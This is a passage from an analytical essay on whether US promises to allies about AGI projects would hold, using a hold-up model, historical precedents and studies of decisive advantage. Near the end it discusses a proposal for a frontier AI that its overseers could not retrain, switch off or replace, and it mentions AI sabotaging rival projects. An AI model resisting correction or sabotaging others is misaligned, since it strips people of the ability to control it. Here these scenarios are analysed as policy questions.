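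Tariff relief alone could be worth a lot. Cutting a tariff from 25% to 15% saves up to $10 billion a year on every $100 billion of exports, though American buyers would have borne some of that cost. The pledges also cost less than their headline amounts, because most of the money is meant to come back. If all of Japan's projects did as badly as the one that returned 1.8%, Japan would lose about a quarter of the value of its investment, or roughly $140 billion of the $550 billion, but it could lose nothing if the projects did well.

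The pledges could have been a sensible purchase for Japan and Korea even if they bought no control. But the two governments paid for lasting tariff relief and got a promise the United States can revise whenever it wants something else.

Korea's yearly cap may be its most valuable term. Kim Jung-kwan called it a deal-breaker in the negotiations, according to The Financial News (2025), mainly because sending so many dollars abroad at once could have weakened the Korean currency. The cap should also leave Korea with at least $120 billion of its $200 billion unspent when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Korea could then ask the next administration for reserved computing power in return for the rest. Japan is supposed to have paid everything by then, so it would have to offer new money.

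## Would the stakes of AGI break such a bargain?

Korea's unspent money gives it influence only while Washington still wants the money, and the same is true of Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. A successful AGI project might do much of the work that allied engineers and factories now do for the United States, whereas no experiment aboard the Space Station could have ended NASA's need for its partners. It might also make the United States so powerful that it could break its promises with little consequence.

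### A simple model of hold-up

A simple model of repeated dealings shows when a promise is likely to hold. The numbers here are only an illustration.

Suppose an ally's yearly contribution is worth v to the United States, after subtracting what the ally gets in return. The United States can keep its promise or break it for a one-time gain G, for example by taking over the ally's computing power. If it breaks the promise, the ally stops contributing from the next year on.

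In the model, the United States cares somewhat less about next year than about this year, and δ is the weight it gives next year. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today, and a dollar the year after counts as 81 cents. The United States would therefore lose δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to δv/(1−δ). It keeps its word as long as G is no larger than this total.

If v is 10 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 90. If AGI then takes over most of what the ally's engineers did, so that v falls to 2, the limit drops to 18. A gain of 30 from breaking the bargain would not have tempted the United States before, but now it would.

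A race can lower the limit further. If American leaders think the next year will decide who dominates, they will care less about what an ally could supply afterwards, so δ falls too.

| Weight on next year | Limit if v = 10 | Limit if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 90 | 18 |
| δ = 0.5 | 10 | 2 |

These limits are probably too high, because they assume the ally never comes back. ESA, for example, blocked part of its Station budget in November 2001 and released some of it 18 months later. If an ally stayed away for only two years, the United States would lose about 17 rather than 90 in the best case above.

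High stakes don't automatically raise G. The United States could dominate China and still give Japan its computing time. It gains from breaking its promise only if an ally's rights get in the way at a critical moment. The United States might train faster with the ally's tenth of the computing power, the ally's copy of the weights might leak to a rival, and the ally's vote might delay a release. So the stronger an ally's rights are, the more the United States might gain by taking them back.

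Bostrom describes two broken agreements that fit the model quite well. In one, an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Sioux exclusive rights to the Black Hills of South Dakota. The discovery of gold there raised the gain from breaking the treaty, and the army seized the land in 1876–77. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, which they have refused because they want the land back.

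The other case is the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both sides agreed to end it. But in 1946, once the bomb worked and British help was presumably worth less, Congress cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to recreate it at great expense. The Senate had never ratified the wartime agreements, so an ally with a treaty would have somewhat better protection, though the United States broke its treaty with the Sioux.

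### How one country might pull far ahead

A country has a **decisive strategic advantage** if its lead in technology and other strengths is large enough for it to dominate the world. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, explain how the first AGI project might get one. If AGI can improve AI faster than people can, it could soon produce systems far more capable than itself, often called an **intelligence explosion**. The project might then automate almost the entire economy, build an army very quickly, sabotage competing AI projects and disarm other countries without bloodshed. They admit that this is speculative.

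MacAskill and Hadshar think the size of the lead would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the improvement lasted and how far the project could manage without outsiders. The last factor matters most to allies. They acknowledge that other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening to withhold chipmaking parts until they got the model weights, but add that this would be less likely if the leading project were a coalition that already included the whole chip supply chain. An ally should therefore settle its rights before it commits its part of that chain to the project.

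A country might also become dominant through economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a larger economy could grow faster than a smaller one, because AGI would let a country turn its output into more labour by building more computers and robots. Suppose an economy of size 1 initially grows at 5% a year and one of size 2 at 10%, and their growth rates rise in proportion to their size. After nine years the smaller economy reaches about 1.8 and the larger one 20, so the larger has gone from twice the size of the smaller to 11 times.

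Forethought suggests that free trade among the other countries could slow this down. If they traded as a single larger economy, the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise could take the United States to about 70%.

The United States would also lose foreign suppliers such as ASML if it stopped trading. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if the American economy were doubling every year, it would recover within two years, and American leaders might consider the loss small compared with permanent dominance.

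Forethought takes more seriously the objection that technology would spread. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. American companies would want to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. Forethought thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is more likely to make such an effort, aimed at authoritarian countries. The allies would then be part of the group that pulled ahead, at least at first.

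### How likely is a decisive advantage?

The political scientist James Fearon gives the main military argument against it. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. He argues that AGI would not enable a country to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its control systems off computer networks. He adds that even a much richer country could not safely invade a nuclear power.

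This reassures China and Russia more than it reassures most American allies. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American protection. A nuclear deterrent is also of little use against a broken promise about computing time, since no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over such a breach.

Technology has usually spread before its inventors could entrench their lead. An article about a RAND report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites British machinery and American semiconductors as examples. In January 2025, despite US export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. But the article points out that a country can match the leader's AI capabilities and still lag economically if the leader has already used its AI much more widely.

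DeepSeek's success is also old evidence by AI standards. Forethought notes that when a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its output. Anthropic offers its strongest cybersecurity models only to vetted organisations, which makes this kind of copying harder.

Competition between American companies does little for an ally's security. In June 2026 new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were powerful enough to worry the US government, so neither company seems to be far ahead of the other. An ally can use their competition to negotiate a lower price, but Washington can restrict them both. The ally's security depends more on how far behind the frontier it would be if it had to use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, or a Chinese one.

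The same delay would matter much more if AI took over AI research. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites estimates by Eth and Davidson that AI software currently improves enough to match a doubling of computing power about every six months. At that rate, an ally six months behind in software would need twice as much computing power to match the leader. Eth and Davidson think automated research could shorten the doubling time to one or two months. An ally six months behind would then need between eight and 64 times as much. The shorter doubling times are projections, and shortages of chips for experiments might prevent them.

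Sytsma also simulates competition between a leading economy and a follower. Better AI helps the leader use AI more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. He ran the simulation 4,000 times, varying the assumptions and giving the leader a temporary head start of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times richer within 20 years.

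These shares reflect the values Sytsma chose to simulate, so they aren't probabilities. For each of the 4,000 runs, he picked a rate at which a technological lead widens or shrinks by itself. He drew the rates evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make the lead widen, so he assumed an intelligence explosion in roughly 2,500 runs. The leader became 100 times richer in nearly four-fifths of those runs, but in only about one in eighteen of the others. The results therefore depend largely on whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement. Sytsma also assumed that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its developers can control it.

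Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, but a cyberattack or a new weapon might give it a military advantage within a few months. Forethought, which takes the possibility of dominance seriously, also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. A gradual lead seems more likely than a sudden one, but an ally signing a treaty for decades can't ignore the possibility of a sudden lead.

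American leaders might break a promise because they believed AGI was about to be decisive, even if they were wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, makes a similar point about war, arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Frelinger and Mueller warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026) that expecting an overwhelming advantage for the first country to reach AGI could start a dangerous race.

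### Which protections would still work?

The table gives rough judgements about an ally's protections in each case.

| Protection | If the lead grows over years | If it becomes decisive within months |
|---|---|---|
| Older or open models | Useful substitute | Too far behind |
| Withholding machines and chips | Strong | Mostly too late |
| Cutting power to data centres on allied soil | Strong | Useful if much of the project is there |
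| Staged delivery | Strong | Ally keeps only what it has received |
| Reputation with other allies | Moderate | Weak |
| Shared costs and a wider coalition | Moderate | Weak |
| AI designed to respect allies' rights | Hard to verify | Useful only if already in place |

**Chips and power.** AGI might at first make some allies more valuable, because it could do the work of researchers and programmers before it could do the work of a lithography factory. Forethought makes this point in a blog post about how "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, could keep their influence. AI needs factories, physical labour and experienced suppliers to create most of its economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. If v rose from 10 to 15, the limit in the model would rise from 90 to 135. The limit would fall later, once robots could build the factories.

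Sytsma's results support this for a slow lead. When the leader became 100 times richer than the follower without an intelligence explosion, it almost always got there by spending its extra income on hardware. A leader that grows this way keeps needing suppliers. Sytsma also tested letting the follower restrict the leader's chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest restrictions prevented the 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the runs that would otherwise have reached it. With an intelligence explosion, they prevented it in only 11.5%, or about a quarter if the follower acted much earlier.

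Sytsma had a rival in mind, but allied governments control more of the American supply chain than China does, so their restrictions might do more damage. A Dutch ban on new machines, however, would take a year or more to have an effect, which would be too late if the decisive work took six months. An ally that hosted data centres could act sooner by cutting off their electricity. Russia's position on the Station was similarly strong because the others needed its engines all the time.

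An ally can reduce the temptation to cheat by delivering its contribution in stages. Suppose the United States could gain 30 by breaking its promise after a single large delivery, but has reason to keep the promise only if that gain is below 18. If the ally delivers a third at a time and receives its own benefits at each stage, the United States can gain only about 10 by cheating at any point, so it has reason to continue. ESA did something like this when it waited to see how its first cargo ship performed before ordering the next.

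An ally supplying an AGI project could exchange a month's supply of chips for a month's computing time on the newest model. The ally would need to prevent the United States from building up a large stock of chips, and to get something lasting in return, such as research findings or trained staff.

Carrying out the bargain in stages can't divide a benefit that arrives all at once. If one final model gave the United States a decisive advantage, the earlier stages would not have reduced its temptation to exclude the ally at that point. The arrangement could also fail sooner if the ally foresaw this, because the ally would have little reason to deliver the last chips, and the United States would then have less reason to keep its word at the stage before.

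If the United States cheated the Netherlands, its reputation might suffer, and Japan might become less willing to supply chemicals or host American troops. In the model, suppose the Dutch contribution is worth only 2 a year, but the United States would lose another 8 a year from damage to its other alliances. The limit then goes back up from 18 to 90.

Reputation protects the bargain only if other allies notice a breach, care about it and have an alternative. Britain joined NATO with the United States three years after the United States ended their nuclear cooperation, because it still needed American protection. Italy agreed to build a lunar habitat for NASA a week after NASA decided to drop Gateway. A decisive advantage from AGI would weaken the effect of reputation further, because the United States could need all its allies less at the same time.

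Forethought considers a related argument that allies might use. In its example, 51 of 100 people with equal wealth form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone invited into the first bloc should worry about being left out of the second. By the same logic, allies that help the United States leave China behind should ask what would stop the United States from leaving them behind next. Forethought thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, but this would reassure allies less if American politics changed.

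The United States might keep its promises because it benefits from having partners. Forethought suggests that allies could help pay for the project, give it priority for scarce chips and persuade chipmakers to expand. Foreign researchers might be more willing to join a project that their own governments helped to run, and some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a purely national one.

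Money is probably the weakest of these reasons. Forethought extrapolates that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, but the United States could easily afford the much cheaper computing cluster that Abecassis and colleagues expect in 2028. And if AGI made the country vastly richer, it would no longer need allied money at either price. Americans who feared their government would misuse AGI might still want allies involved as a check, but the government might want to keep them out.

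If AGI made allied contributions worthless, an ally would need some other way to hold the United States to its word, perhaps shutdown switches in American data centres. Forethought also suggests that allies should be willing to sell their chips and machines to China if the United States denies them access to its AI. That threat might help them negotiate early on, but it would be hard to believe from countries that rely on American troops, and it could destroy the alliance it was meant to protect. Both threats would lose force once the United States could defend itself against them.

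Forethought's most ambitious idea is to train the most powerful AI to refuse orders to attack or subjugate other countries, and perhaps to guarantee them equal access to frontier models. The United States would give up little it claims to want. But the promise would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build another, which would mean permanently handing some military and political power to a machine. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. Allies would also find the arrangement very hard to verify, because they would have to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower this one.

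Forethought expects allies to lose influence as the American lead grows, so it thinks they should push for such commitments early. But Washington may also be least worried about losing allies at that stage. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to expect AI to be about as important as electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion. In that case, they would care more about sharing the cost and less about allied threats. An ally could then ask for rights that seem minor to Washington at the time, such as hosting a data centre or receiving a copy of each new model.
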